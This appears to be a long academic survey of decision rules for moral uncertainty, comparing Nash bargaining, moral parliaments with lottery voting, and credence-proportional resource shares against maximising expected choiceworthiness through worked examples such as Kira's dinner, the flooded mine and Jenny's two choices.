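In the 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of MEC, the one that sets the theories' units by the spread of their scores. Their main reasons were that the rule's aversion to moral risk takes the wrong form, as the coin toss shows, and that its verdicts change when a person settles several decisions together instead of one at a time. In her slides, Greaves likewise called the Nash rule "if anything slightly inferior". The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, repeats this judgment in its summary of the working paper, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023), *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*.

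In the abstract of the journal version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) no longer rank the Nash model against MEC. They present the Nash model as one way to make Bostrom's "extremely underspecified" parliament precise. They report that it and the same version of MEC both do much of what people had hoped for, and they leave open which is superior.

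The abstract reports no new result in favour of bargaining, but concessions already in the draft help explain the more cautious verdict. The draft called its conclusion "not completely clear-cut" and named fanaticism as the best reason to resist it. Neither of its main objections to bargaining is decisive. The coin-toss objection applies in full only where returns do not diminish. The objection about settling decisions together also affects the narrow version of variance voting, and a defender of the broad version has to say which options set the units.

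A defender of bargaining has to justify a disagreement point in much the same way, and none of the three kinds works well in every case. Kaczmarek and colleagues later based the disagreement point on what each theory's representative could do with its share of the person's resources.

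## A parliament that votes by lottery, 2021

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt made Bostrom's parliament precise by keeping the bargaining and dropping the votes. Newberry and Ord kept both in a 2021 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. They regard the moral parliament as a family of methods, because real assemblies vote in many ways and every known voting method has some theoretical defect, but they tentatively prefer one version.

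In the simplest case, each percentage point of credence gives a theory one delegate, so the parliament has 100 members. The person presents each decision as a motion with several options. Before voting, the delegates negotiate. They can trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose a new option, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option, and a lottery picks the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This method, called proportional chances voting, resembles the random dictator lottery, except that delegates bargain before they vote, so they may back a compromise that no theory ranks first.

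An invented choice shows why the lottery might encourage compromise.

| Option | Score on T₁ | Score on T₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 10 |
| C | 6 | 6 |

If each theory has 50 delegates who all vote for their favourites, A and B each have a 50% chance of winning, which gives an expected value of 5.5 on either theory. Both sides do better if everyone votes for C. As in Bostrom's sketch, the lottery gives even a majority a reason to look for such an option.

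But the lottery alone isn't enough, as Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino (2024) explain in *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus*, a study of voting by real groups. Drawing one ballot at random divides power proportionally, since 30% of the voters can guarantee their choice a 30% chance, but it gives nobody a reason to vote for a compromise, even one that everybody ranks second. In the example, if T₂'s delegates vote for C, T₁'s delegates expect 8 by voting for A and only 6 by voting for C. If T₂'s delegates vote for B, T₁'s expect 5.5 from A and 3.5 from C. So T₁'s delegates should vote for A whatever T₂'s do. The same reasoning leads T₂'s delegates to vote for B, and both sides expect 5.5 when they could have had 6 by all voting for C.

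Heitzig and colleagues solve this by letting voters make conditional commitments, so that a vote moves to the compromise only if enough other votes move too. Newberry and Ord's parliament relies on negotiation instead, so its delegates must keep their promises, and Newberry and Ord don't explain what would make them do so. The delegates are imaginary, so they can be assumed to be honest, but the argument that the lottery rewards compromise depends on this assumption.

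### Delegates who are wrong about the rules

A real lottery will sometimes pick an option that hardly anyone supports. Heitzig and colleagues recommend their lottery methods for groups that make frequent, low-stakes decisions, which would exclude many moral decisions. Newberry and Ord avoid the problem by keeping Bostrom's pretended lottery, in which delegates believe a lottery will decide but the option with the most votes wins. Bostrom called this pretence a "postulate" in a comment reproduced in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. Newberry and Ord admit that members of a real parliament would eventually notice, but think we can stipulate that imaginary delegates never do.

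We can imagine members with a false belief without contradiction, but it is harder to imagine them also being good advocates for their theories. If the parliament meets repeatedly, they have to forget how earlier votes turned out but still keep promises they made before those votes. They may also bargain for something that the person will never give them.

Suppose T₁ has 80 delegates and T₂ has 20. Without a deal, T₁'s delegates expect a value of 8.2 and T₂'s expect 2.8. Then 20 of T₁'s delegates offer to vote for C if all of T₂'s delegates do the same. The deal leaves 60 votes for A and 40 for C, which raises the expected values to 8.4 and 3, so both sides accept. The person then does A because it has the most votes. T₂'s delegates gave up their votes for B in exchange for what they thought was a 40% chance of C, and they get the option they like least.

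With 70 delegates against 30, the mistake hurts the majority. The delegates might agree to put 60 votes behind C and 40 behind A, so the person would choose C. T₁'s delegates accept because they value the deal at 7.6 and the alternative at 7.3, but they could have had 10 by voting for A and refusing to negotiate.

The pretence therefore protects the person from absurd results and still gives a minority some influence when a good compromise is available. But it removes the guaranteed chance of winning that made the lottery fair. If a single theory with 20% credence dissents in a one-off choice between two options, and the delegates have nothing to trade, its preferred option would win a fifth of the time under a real lottery. Under the pretended one, it would never win.

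### Kira's parliament

Newberry and Ord return to Kira's dinner, where Human Welfare has 40 delegates, Vertebrate Welfare 30, Animal Welfare 10 and No Pork 20. They expect these delegates to settle on the lentil curry. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pork pie, the ten from Animal Welfare strongly oppose the linguine with clams, and nobody strongly opposes the curry. Since every vote seems to add to an option's chance of winning, the Animal Welfare delegates have reason to talk others out of the linguine, and everyone outside Human Welfare has reason to talk its delegates out of the pie.

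Newberry and Ord call the curry the most plausible outcome but acknowledge that the example doesn't contain enough detail for a formal verdict. Much of their verdict is judgement, because delegates may want to change someone's vote without having anything to offer for it. On Human Welfare, the curry is the worst meal on the menu, so that theory's delegates can't gain from a unanimous vote for it, whatever they expect to happen otherwise. To support it, they would have to receive something on another motion.

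If dinner is the only motion, bargaining can easily lead to the linguine. The No Pork delegates have no preference between the linguine and the curry, so suppose they would otherwise split their votes evenly. The pie then gets 40 votes, the linguine 40 and the curry 20. The ten No Pork delegates who would have voted for the curry offer to switch to the linguine if eight Human Welfare delegates switch to it from the pie. If Kira's enjoyment of the linguine would be halfway between her enjoyment of the other two meals, both sides gain, and the linguine wins with 58 votes.

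Even with every No Pork vote, the curry has only 30 votes, and to beat the pie it would need another 11 from Vertebrate Welfare, whose delegates slightly prefer the linguine. The Animal Welfare delegates would gladly trade for those votes, and small concessions would be enough if Kira had other decisions to make. Newberry and Ord allow such trades, so their verdict is reasonable for a parliament with a long agenda, but their own rules don't support it for a single dinner.

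### Compromises and straight lines

Newberry and Ord think the parliament matches our intuitions about compromise better than MEC does. They plot each option as a point on a diagram, with its choiceworthiness on T₁ along one axis and on T₂ along the other. Option A is excellent on T₁ and barely acceptable on T₂, and option B is the reverse. Many people would find neither satisfactory and would prefer something in between.

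An indifference curve joins the points that a rule ranks equally. Under MEC these curves are always straight lines, because the rule adds up the scores with fixed weights:

w × (score on T₁) + (1 − w) × (score on T₂) = constant

The weight w combines the person's credence in T₁ with the exchange rate between the two theories' units. To find MEC's choice, one draws a line beyond all the options, with its slope set by w, and slides it towards them until it touches one. The line touches A or B first unless the compromise is far enough out. With A at (10, 1) and B at (1, 10), the results are as follows.

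| Compromise on offer | Values of w for which MEC chooses it |
|---|---|
| (5, 5) | none |
| (6, 6) | 44% to 56% |
| (8, 8) | 22% to 78% |

MEC thus readily chooses a compromise that both theories rate highly, and has trouble only with compromises close to the line between A and B, or below it. The parliament does better on the middle row. Suppose that the scores are comparable as they stand, so that w is the credence in T₁, and that the delegates never settle for a deal when another would be better for both sides. The option at (6, 6) then gets the most votes whenever credence in T₁ is between about 28% and 72%, whereas MEC chooses A at 70%.

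No version of MEC ever chooses an option like the one at (5, 5). Newberry and Ord suggest that some parliaments could, and conclude that those parliaments are formally distinct from MEC. But their own lottery parliament would not choose it in a single decision if its delegates judge lotteries by their average result. Without a deal, the delegates expect a lottery between A and B, whose average result is always a point on the line joining them. The option at (5, 5) is below that line, so it can't be better than the lottery for both sides.

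It isn't clear that this counts against the parliament, since a fair coin toss between A and B is worth 5.5 on each theory and the middle course is worth only 5. The intuition that favours the middle course may just be a dislike of gambling.

### Cycles and the price of avoiding fanaticism

Newberry and Ord regard the voting cycle that Cotton-Barratt raised in 2014, a version of the Condorcet paradox, as a major theoretical problem. With three equally probable theories, two thirds of the delegates can prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. The parliament's judgements are then intransitive, because it ranks A above B and B above C but not A above C. The lottery doesn't help, since a vote on two options leaves no room for compromise. MEC avoids cycles when its units stay fixed, because every option then has a single score. The parliament can avoid them only by settling many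 decisions together, which soon becomes unmanageable.

Newberry and Ord reply that a drawback of this kind is almost unavoidable for any rule that resists fanaticism. They rely on Beckstead's earlier work on factual uncertainty. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) present the argument through a story in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for a hundred years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and makes it only 0.1% less likely. After 50,000 exchanges, she has less than one chance in 10²¹ of getting anything, and she dies that night.

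If she should refuse one of these exchanges no matter how large the prize, the correct theory is timid. If she should accept them all, and transitivity holds, the last ticket is better than the first. The theory is then reckless: for any certain good, however great, and any chance, however tiny, some finite prize makes the chance better than the certain good. The only other possibility is that transitivity fails, so that the last ticket is worse than the first even though each exchange is an improvement.

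Newberry and Ord equate recklessness with fanaticism. Replacing the devil's probabilities with credences shows whether their parliament is timid or reckless. Suppose the first exchange gives the woman a ticket worth ten years on theories holding 99.9% of her credence and nothing on the rest, the second gives her a ticket worth a hundred years on theories holding 99.9% of that credence, and so on. In a vote between one ticket and the next, nearly all the delegates who have a preference support the exchange. In a vote between the original year and any ticket from the 693rd onwards, most delegates support the original year, because more than half of her credence is in theories on which the later ticket is worthless. The parliament's majority preferences here are cyclic, rather than timid or reckless.

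Beckstead and Thomas also show that refusing to compare theories' units does not by itself prevent fanaticism. They assume that a person and all her theories rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, and that she prefers one prospect to another if it is better on some theory and worse on none. By Harsanyi's theorem, her utility is then a weighted sum of the theories' utilities. If even one theory's utility has no upper limit, neither does hers, and she is reckless however little credence she has in that theory. Any rule that avoids this must drop at least one of these assumptions. My Favourite Theory drops both, and the parliament drops expected utility.

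The cycles are easier to excuse because the alternatives also have serious problems. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless person will prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite good, and that under a timid theory the best choice can depend on events in remote regions that nobody can affect. They are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they accept that their arguments could support doing so. Newberry and Ord leave open whether a timid rule for moral uncertainty would work better than their parliament.

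### Rival rules as parliaments

Newberry and Ord suggest that the other main rules can be redescribed as parliaments with different procedures.

| Rule | Parliamentary procedure |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | The party with the most delegates decides everything |
| My Favourite Option | Approval voting: delegates vote for every option their theory permits, without strategy or deals |
| MEC | Range voting: delegates score every option and the highest total wins, without strategy or deals |

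Different ways of comparing theories correspond to different restrictions on the scores delegates can give. Delegates might have to report choiceworthiness honestly on a common scale, or they might have to give their worst option 0 and their best option 1, as in Lockhart's method of equal ranges.

Newberry and Ord concede that this could suggest that the parliament "adds little of substance to the debate". If every rule is a parliament, the advice to do what one's parliament would decide doesn't exclude anything. They answer that the common framework makes the rules easier to compare and lets philosophers borrow from political theory, where few people would defend dictatorship by the largest party. But MacAskill's analogy with voting already allowed most of that borrowing. Also, a political objection to a rule carries over only if theories, like citizens, can have a claim to fair treatment.

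The redescription helps show how much depends on what the delegates may do. Heitzig and colleagues point out that strategic voters under range voting rarely have a reason to give anything but the highest or lowest score. A majority faction can make its favourite win by giving every other option zero. If the delegates in MEC's parliament could vote strategically, a theory with 51% credence would therefore win every time, and MEC would behave like My Favourite Theory. The rules differ because they restrict delegates differently, and picturing a parliament doesn't settle which restrictions to adopt.

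Newberry and Ord's own version does have substantive implications, since it chooses (6, 6) in cases where MEC would not and produces cycles that MEC avoids. The negotiations are its least developed part. Newberry and Ord accept that fully specifying an ideal moral parliament may be about as hard as finding the best political constitution, on which political theorists have not agreed.

They also defend the parliament as a practical aid. They suggest that even if MEC is the correct standard, a person may come closer to meeting it by imagining a debate than by trying to calculate expected choiceworthiness. This is plausible for someone who doesn't know how to score a broken promise against a death. It is less reassuring in Kira's case, where imagining the debate leads her to the curry, but working out what the delegates could trade over a single dinner leads her to the linguine.

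## Resources instead of votes, 2022 to 2025

In Newberry and Ord's parliament, delegates for the theories bargain and then vote, and the result binds all of them. Another approach divides a person's money or time among the theories in proportion to her credence in each, and an imagined representative of each theory spends its share as that theory recommends.

Votes and shares suit different choices. A country either has a carbon tax or doesn't, and a bystander either diverts a train or doesn't, so the delegates of rival theories have to settle on one option. Jane can divide her charity budget between deworming and soup kitchens. In a vote, if the theory that favours deworming had 70% of her credence, its delegates could send the whole budget there unless the other delegates had something to trade.

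Plant (2022) sketched the idea informally in *Wheeling and dealing*, a post for the Happier Lives Institute, which studies wellbeing, and called it internal bargaining. Lloyd developed a much more detailed version, the Property Rights Theory, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a working paper for the same institute. He had finished a first draft before he read Plant's post or Karnofsky's essays on worldviews. Plant and Lloyd then joined Patrick Kaczmarek to write a simpler version, the Moral Marketplace Theory, which they published in 2025.

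Plant sorted the possible cases by whether the person can divide what she has and by how the theories' aims relate.

| | She can divide her resources | She faces one indivisible choice |
|---|---|---|
| The theories agree | Do what they recommend | Do what they recommend |
| Their aims conflict | Trade | Trade over time, or let the theory with more credence prevail |
| Their aims are unrelated | Split the money | Cannot arise, since choosing one option rules out the other |

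### Why split by credence

Most other rules send everything to one place, as Kaczmarek and colleagues show for MEC. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming is five times as choiceworthy as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the reverse is true. If she spends d% of her fortune on deworming and the rest on soup kitchens, her gift scores 5d + (100 − d) = 100 + 4d on the theory that favours deworming. It scores d + 5 × (100 − d) = 500 − 4d on the other. Its expected choiceworthiness is

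0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

Every dollar moved to deworming raises the total, so she should give deworming everything, which scores 340, compared with 308 for the 60:40 split. With these numbers, a drop in her credence from 51% to 49% would move the whole fortune from one charity to the other.

Lloyd applies the same calculation to a banker who gives away most of her earnings and divides her credence between a theory that favours global health charities (60%) and one that favours climate charities that would help future generations (40%). He adds that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's Nash rule supports a 60:40 split only in simple cases. Suppose the health theory is averse to risk and values a certain 36% of the money as much as a 60% chance of all of it. If the disagreement point is the random dictator lottery, the health representative will accept less to avoid the gamble,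 and the rule gives health only about half. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share. A representative who owns 60% of the budget outright does not face this gamble.

The case for Proportionality starts from the intuition that Jane should divide her money. Lloyd considers whether the urge to divide donations might be a bias, like one that seems to affect investors. Those offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four fifths of their savings into bonds, while those offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four fifths into stocks. He replies that his intuition about the banker survives reflection much better than any similar intuition about factual uncertainty, and that moral uncertainty is different enough to call for a different response.

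One difference is that gains and losses in a casino all come in dollars, while two moral theories may have no common unit. Another is that a gambler who bets on a die many times can expect her luck to even out, but a theory that is wrong about eating meat today will still be wrong tomorrow. Kaczmarek and colleagues also think that someone torn between theories should look for a good compromise rather than a good gamble. These points weaken the argument that MEC must be right because expected utility is right for uncertainty about facts, but they don't show that a compromise should follow the credences exactly.

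Lloyd relies on an analogy with markets. People want incompatible things from limited resources, and one attractive solution is to give everyone a fair share and let them trade. Since trade is voluntary, well-informed people will trade only when both sides gain. By the same analogy, if representatives reach no deal, each spends its own share. Lloyd's disagreement point therefore follows from who owns what, whereas Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had to choose theirs by looking at the answers it produced.

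### Trades and contracts

When each theory's representative controls a separate share of resources, the representatives can undo each other's work. In a case from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people, even happy ones. She could fund a fertility programme that leads to two more births or a contraception programme that leads to two fewer. If each representative spends half the money on its favourite, the programmes cancel out. Both theories rate bed nets against malaria as a decent second choice, but each representative does better by its own theory's standards if it funds its favourite, whatever the other does. Derek Parfit called this kind of problem an "Each-We Dilemma".

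The Moral Marketplace Theory avoids the trap by letting the representatives sign contracts. Let f, c and m be the fractions of the money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest these scores:

Total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m
Anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

Without a contract, f and c are both one half and each theory's score is 0. The Nash solution therefore maximises the product of the two scores, which simplifies to 9m² − 100(f − c)². The product is largest when all the money goes to nets, which gives each theory a score of 3.

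If Jane had 70% credence in total utilitarianism instead of 50%, the split would score 4 on that theory, so its representative would refuse to give everything to nets for a score of 3. The same calculation would then give about 34% of the money to fertility and 66% to nets, raising the score from 4 to 5.4 on total utilitarianism and from −4 to −1.4 on anti-natalism. With scores like these, a representative with £1,000 and an opponent with £1 could both gain by moving £1 each to the compromise, though Plant thought the richer one might prefer to ignore the other.

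Representatives can also trade different kinds of resource. Lloyd imagines Kathleen, who has to choose a career and where to donate. On one theory the world most needs her to do climate research, and on the other it most needs her money for global health. The climate representative can buy some of the health representative's working hours with its share of her savings and wages. Kathleen then spends more of her career on climate research than her credence in that theory alone would call for, works the remaining hours as a software developer and gives all her money to global health. If research jobs are only full-time, the climate representative must buy all of the health representative's hours, which it may not be able to afford. Kathleen might then work as a software developer for her whole career and split her donations.

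Contracts can cover future decisions too. In another of Lloyd's examples, a person with equal credence in two theories must spend 100 units of money now and will receive another 100 later. A good that matters a great deal on one theory is available only now, and one that matters as much on the other theory will be available only later. Each theory scores 750 if each representative spends its own half both times, but 1,100 if each gives up its half when the other theory's good is on sale. This trade gives each theory the most influence over the decisions that matter most by its own standards.

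Kaczmarek and colleagues choose among possible deals with the Nash solution, while Lloyd prefers a rule he calls Position Maximin. It needs only rankings, so it covers theories that don't specify the size of differences or that treat risk unusually. The rule is limited to deals that leave no representative worse off than spending alone, and that can't be improved for one representative without making another worse off. Each deal gets a score from each representative, equal to the fraction of these deals that the representative ranks no higher than it. The rule picks the deal whose lowest score is highest. Suppose three representatives rank three deals X, Y, Z; Z, Y, X; and Y, X, Z. Y is never worse than second for anyone, so its lowest score is two thirds. X and Z each come last for someone, so their lowest score is one third, and the rule picks Y.

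Both methods have counting problems like those that affected earlier rules. Kaczmarek and colleagues give every representative equal weight in the Nash formula, because credences have already determined the shares. If Jane's 70% credence in total utilitarianism were split between two identical versions, both would count in the product, and fertility's part of the deal would rise from 34% to 41%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version avoids this by using credences as exponents, but here that would count credence twice. Position Maximin gives 34% either way, but its results depend on how options are counted, since X ties with Y if the list contains two equally good versions of X. Lloyd assumes that every resource has a natural measure, which prevents this for sums of money but not for lists of separate acts.

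### When credences or evidence change

A person may abandon a theory after its representative has made a bargain. If the representative gave up money this year for control of next year's money, honouring the contract would let a view she no longer holds direct her spending. Lloyd therefore proposes that she decide what to do now as if she had always had her present credences and evidence. Old contracts count only to the extent that the representatives would have signed them given those credences and that evidence.

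This seems right for credences, but it causes trouble for evidence. In Lloyd's example, a person has equal credence in two theories, 100 units to spend now and a 20% chance of another 100 later. By the first theory's standards, the second's use of the later units would be terrible. The first theory's representative therefore spends its present 50 units as the second prefers, in return for control of about 25 of the second's 50 later units if they arrive. The expected score rises from 0 to about 36 on the first theory and from 100 to about 115 on the second.

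If the money does arrive, the person transfers only about 5 units under Lloyd's rule, because that is what the representatives would have agreed to had they known it would arrive. With a transfer of 5 units instead of 25, the side that bought protection had an expected score of about −33 and would have done better to refuse the deal. The representatives sign anyway because Lloyd stipulates that they believe contracts about the future will be strictly enforced. They bargain under a false belief about the rules, like Bostrom's delegates, who believe in a lottery that never takes place.

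### Choices with nothing to divide

Kaczmarek and colleagues test the approach on a case where a runaway trolley is about to kill two strangers. A bystander can stop it by pushing George, who is wearing a heavy backpack, onto the track, which would kill him. The bystander has 10% credence in a theory that requires her to push and 90% in one that forbids it because George has a right not to be harmed. Proportionality gives no guidance here, since even if she could save one stranger by dangling George's legs over the track, she would violate his rights completely rather than by 10%.

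Lloyd also adopts an extension of the Moral Marketplace Theory that gives each representative a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to the credence in its theory. The winner chooses the act, and the representatives can sign contracts before the draw. In the trolley case they have nothing to offer each other, so there is a 10% chance that the bystander pushes George. Lloyd adds that a person with many indivisible things to allocate should hold a separate lottery for each, so that the result approaches proportional shares as the number of things grows.

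Newberry and Ord had objected to letting chance decide what a person may do, and Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about the lottery. One of the three finds it plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They therefore offer an alternative in which the representatives bargain as if the lottery were real, but the person then takes the option with the highest chance of winning. Under this alternative, the bystander leaves George alone. They argue that the purpose of such a theory is to recommend a definite course of action, which a lottery doesn't do. If the representatives make no deal, however, the alternative gives the same verdicts as My Favourite Option, which ignores the stakes.

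Deals are possible in their example of a flooded mine, where ten giraffes are stuck in shaft A and twenty canaries in shaft B. Blocking one shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others, and partially blocking both kills them all. If the rescuer does nothing, some animals in each shaft survive. She gives equal credence to Peter Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts a quarter as much.

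| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Block both partially | 0 | 0 |

Taken literally, Proportionality would require her to divide her bricks between the shafts, which kills every animal. If the representatives get lottery tickets instead, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15 on Singer's view and 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft scores 16 on Singer's view and 8 on Kagan's, so both representatives gain if each promises to block neither shaft after winning.

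MEC gives a different answer if the table's scores are comparable. Blocking shaft B averages 12.5, blocking neither averages 12 and blocking shaft A averages 10, so the rescuer should block shaft B and save the canaries. The bargaining result is also sensitive to credence. If the representatives can also agree on lotteries, the Nash solution recommends blocking neither shaft with certainty only when credence in Singer's view is between 48% and 52%, and outside that range it leaves some chance of blocking a shaft. The alternative without randomising recommends blocking neither whenever that credence is between 24% and 76%, which is a point in its favour.

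Plant considers the more ordinary choice between factory-farmed meat and a salad. The person would prefer the meat and has 60% credence in a view that permits it, but on her other view eating it is seriously wrong. A mixed plate is nearly as bad as the meat on the strict view, and a lottery ignores the difference in stakes. Plant suggests that the representatives would agree on the salad in return for a later concession, such as more charity work than the strict view requires. The permissive side has more credence and could insist on the meat, but it would then lose the strict side's cooperation the next time it needed help. That answer works only if the two sides will bargain again, and it is hard to say how much charity work would be a fair exchange for the salad.

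### Do shares ignore the stakes?

A theory gets the same share however much it says is at stake. Critics might object to this, but it is partly what defenders want. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who can save a child's life through a malaria charity or give to a foundation that converts people to a religion that claims conversion saves them from eternal damnation. Under MEC, the religion could control the whole gift even if she has almost no faith in it. With shares, a credence of one in a million would direct one cent of a $10,000 donation to the foundation.

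Dividing resources by credence also limits how much morality demands. In one example, George has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car. He is fairly sure that he may spend it on himself, but he has some credence in Singer's view that he must give it to people in desperate need. Weighing the stakes favors giving it all, since giving is permissible on both views and keeping the money may be gravely wrong. Under the Moral Marketplace Theory, he may give only the fraction that matches his credence in Singer's view. He may also give everything, because the representative of common-sense morality is indifferent between keeping and giving its share.

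The protection is weaker when nothing can be divided. Giving the theories lottery tickets instead amounts to a random dictatorship, with the same weakness. In the example from the debate over the Nash rule, where a theory with 1% credence favours a catastrophe, the Moral Marketplace Theory also recommends conceding to that theory outright.

Lloyd considers a sharper version of the complaint, in which someone moves her credence from one theory to another that is identical except that everything matters a hundred times as much. This can transform what she ought to do under MEC, but it doesn't change her shares. He replies that such comparisons between theories make no sense, and cites the familiar problem of comparing average and total utilitarianism. Any exchange rate between those two makes one theory's stakes absurdly large compared with the other's in some choices.

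MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord had offered an easier comparison, between two versions of utilitarianism that differ only about whether animals count. They thought it obvious that saving a human life matters equally on both. Lloyd answers that one could just as well say it matters more on the version that counts only human welfare. His reply shows that we need not accept the comparison, but a person who still finds it obvious has to ignore that belief to use his rule.

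### Who owns the shares

A more basic objection is that these theories assume the division they are supposed to justify. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's model, credence sets bargaining weight, and proportional shares follow only in some cases. In the marketplace, the representatives own proportional shares before they bargain, so it is unsurprising that the person often splits her money that way.

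Lloyd answers with the idea of a fair share, which he takes from markets. But a market's starting distribution needs its own defence, and the usual defences appeal to what people deserve or need. Sepielli had objected to Lockhart that theories, unlike people, can't suffer unfair treatment, and the same objection applies here. The strongest support for the starting shares is therefore still the intuition about cases like Jane's. Kaczmarek and colleagues acknowledge that this intuition is attractive partly because the two charities don't affect each other and the decision is unusually important on both theories.

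Ownership also determines who pays to prevent harm. Lloyd illustrates the market with a person who knows embarrassing things about someone else and has a legal right to repeat them, so the other person must pay for silence. Similarly, a theory's representative may spend its share on something other theories condemn, and their representatives must pay it not to. In the version of Jane's case where anti-natalism has 30% credence, its representative owns 30% of the money, but the bargain moves two thirds of the total to nets because the representative could otherwise have used its share to undo part of the fertility programme.

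### Moral inquiry and regress

Plant compared internal bargaining with MEC and My Favourite Theory on eight features. He thought bargaining did well on six, including sensitivity to stakes and independence from how one counts theories. He put question marks beside the other two, the value of moral information and the threat of a regress.

His example of the problem with moral information is a philanthropist who has 40% credence in one theory and 60% in another, and who suspects that studying ethics would bring both to 50%. The representative of the 60% theory would oppose the study and the other would support it, whatever its value to the philanthropist. A fully consistent person would already have moved to 50%, but her representatives would then see nothing to gain from moral inquiry, as Bostrom's delegates did.

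Like the repair suggested for those delegates, Lloyd's solution makes each representative certain that its own theory is true. Suppose a person with equal credence in two theories can pay to consult an infallible oracle before spending 100 units. Without the oracle, the representatives will agree on a compromise worth 900 on each theory. With it, each representative expects the oracle to confirm its theory, which would give it the whole budget and a score of 1,000 minus the oracle's price. Both therefore favour consulting the oracle at any price below 100, which is the same limit that MEC sets.

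Such confident representatives would also want to bet against each other. Suppose the person expects an argument that will raise their credence in one of the two theories to 70%, but doesn't know which. Each representative thinks the argument will probably favour its own theory, so each would agree to give up its 30% share if it loses, in return for the other's 30% share if it wins. The person would then give everything to whichever theory the argument favoured. Lloyd's rule about changed evidence cancels these bets, because the representatives would not have made them if they had known the result. Kaczmarek and colleagues include no such rule, so their simpler theory would need one if it were combined with his account of moral inquiry.

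The regress arises because a person can be unsure how to handle moral uncertainty. Plant notes that the representatives cannot be unsure, since they are certain by stipulation, but he accepts that the person herself may divide her credence among internal bargaining, MEC and My Favourite Theory. Lloyd argues that the analogy between moral and factual uncertainty makes the problem worse. By that analogy, someone unsure whether to be cautious about factual risks would have to be unsure whether to be cautious about moral ones, then unsure how to handle that doubt, and so on. If she rejects the analogy, she can consistently be certain of the Property Rights Theory whatever she thinks about factual risk. That gives her no reason to be certain, though, and philosophers' disagreement about these rules is a good reason not to be.

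## Trading influence between longtermist and near-term theories

Lloyd's representatives could trade money now for money later. Representatives can also trade across unrelated choices, so that one gets its way on a gift and the other on a rule of conduct. These trades matter most to someone torn between longtermist theories, which give most weight to effects on the far future, and near-term theories, which give most weight to people or animals living now or soon. The two kinds of theory often disagree about which choice is right and which choices are important, and they can trade because they disagree about importance.

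### Jenny's two choices

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate this with Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give $1 million to local homeless people or to work that reduces the risk of human extinction. She splits her credence equally between total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory. Each cell lists the utilitarian score first, then the common-sense score.

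| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction-risk work | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Support homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

Under utilitarianism, the choice of charity makes a difference of 19 points and the choice about killing makes a difference of 1. Under the common-sense theory, these numbers are reversed.

If Jenny settles each choice separately, the Nash rule recommends a fair coin toss each time, because each choice has two options and her credences are equal. The four combinations are then equally likely, and the average score is 0 on both theories. She has a one in four chance of killing someone and supporting the homeless, which scores −9 on both.

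If the representatives settle the two choices together, the utilitarian representative can give way on killing and the common-sense representative can give way on the money. Jenny then lets two die and funds the extinction-risk work. Each theory loses 1 point through its concession, so this outcome scores 9 on both.

The deal does not require a common unit, because each representative only has to compare the two gaps on its own theory's scale. When the Nash rule settles several issues together, it therefore tends to decide each one in favor of the theory for which that issue has higher relative stakes.

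The deal also doesn't depend on equal credences. It is better on both theories than separate lotteries weighted by credence whenever credence in utilitarianism is between 5% and 95%. A theory with little credence can therefore determine where a whole donation goes, but how easily depends on the disagreement point. If Jenny has 10% credence in utilitarianism and the disagreement point combines the worst scores (−10 on each theory), the Nash rule recommends the deal outright. If the disagreement point is the random dictator lottery, the rule gives extinction-risk work only about a 30% chance of getting the money. Even the first result isn't obviously fanatical, since the common-sense theory loses only 1 point from the concession.

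The scores assume that each theory lets gains on one of its concerns make up for losses on another. A representative of a theory that forbids all killing could not let Jenny kill today in return for any number of later concessions, and the Nash rule cannot represent such a theory. Bundling is easier to defend when the concessions are about money than when they are about what a person may do to someone else.

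### One large decision or many small ones

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call settling Jenny's choices one at a time small-world modelling, and settling them together grand-world modelling. The statistician Leonard Savage and others had discussed a similar problem in ordinary decision theory. The largest possible model, covering everything a person might ever do, is the most fundamental, but nobody can use it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt argue that a usable theory must therefore give roughly the same answers under many smaller descriptions of a situation, because no single small description is privileged. In Jenny's case, the Nash rule gives substantially different answers under different descriptions.

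MEC passes this test if the scores are comparable and all the theories agree that the issues are independent. With the scores in the table, letting two die costs 1 point on utilitarianism and gains 19 on the common-sense theory, so MEC favours it at equal credences whatever Jenny does with the money. MEC favours the extinction-risk work for the same reason. However, Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that MEC has the same problem if each theory's scores are first rescaled to the options at hand. Variance voting, for example, gives both theories the same gap when there are only two options, so Jenny's two choices are both ties if she makes them separately. If she considers all four combinations at once, variance voting selects the deal. The objection therefore favours only versions of MEC whose units stay fixed from one decision to the next.

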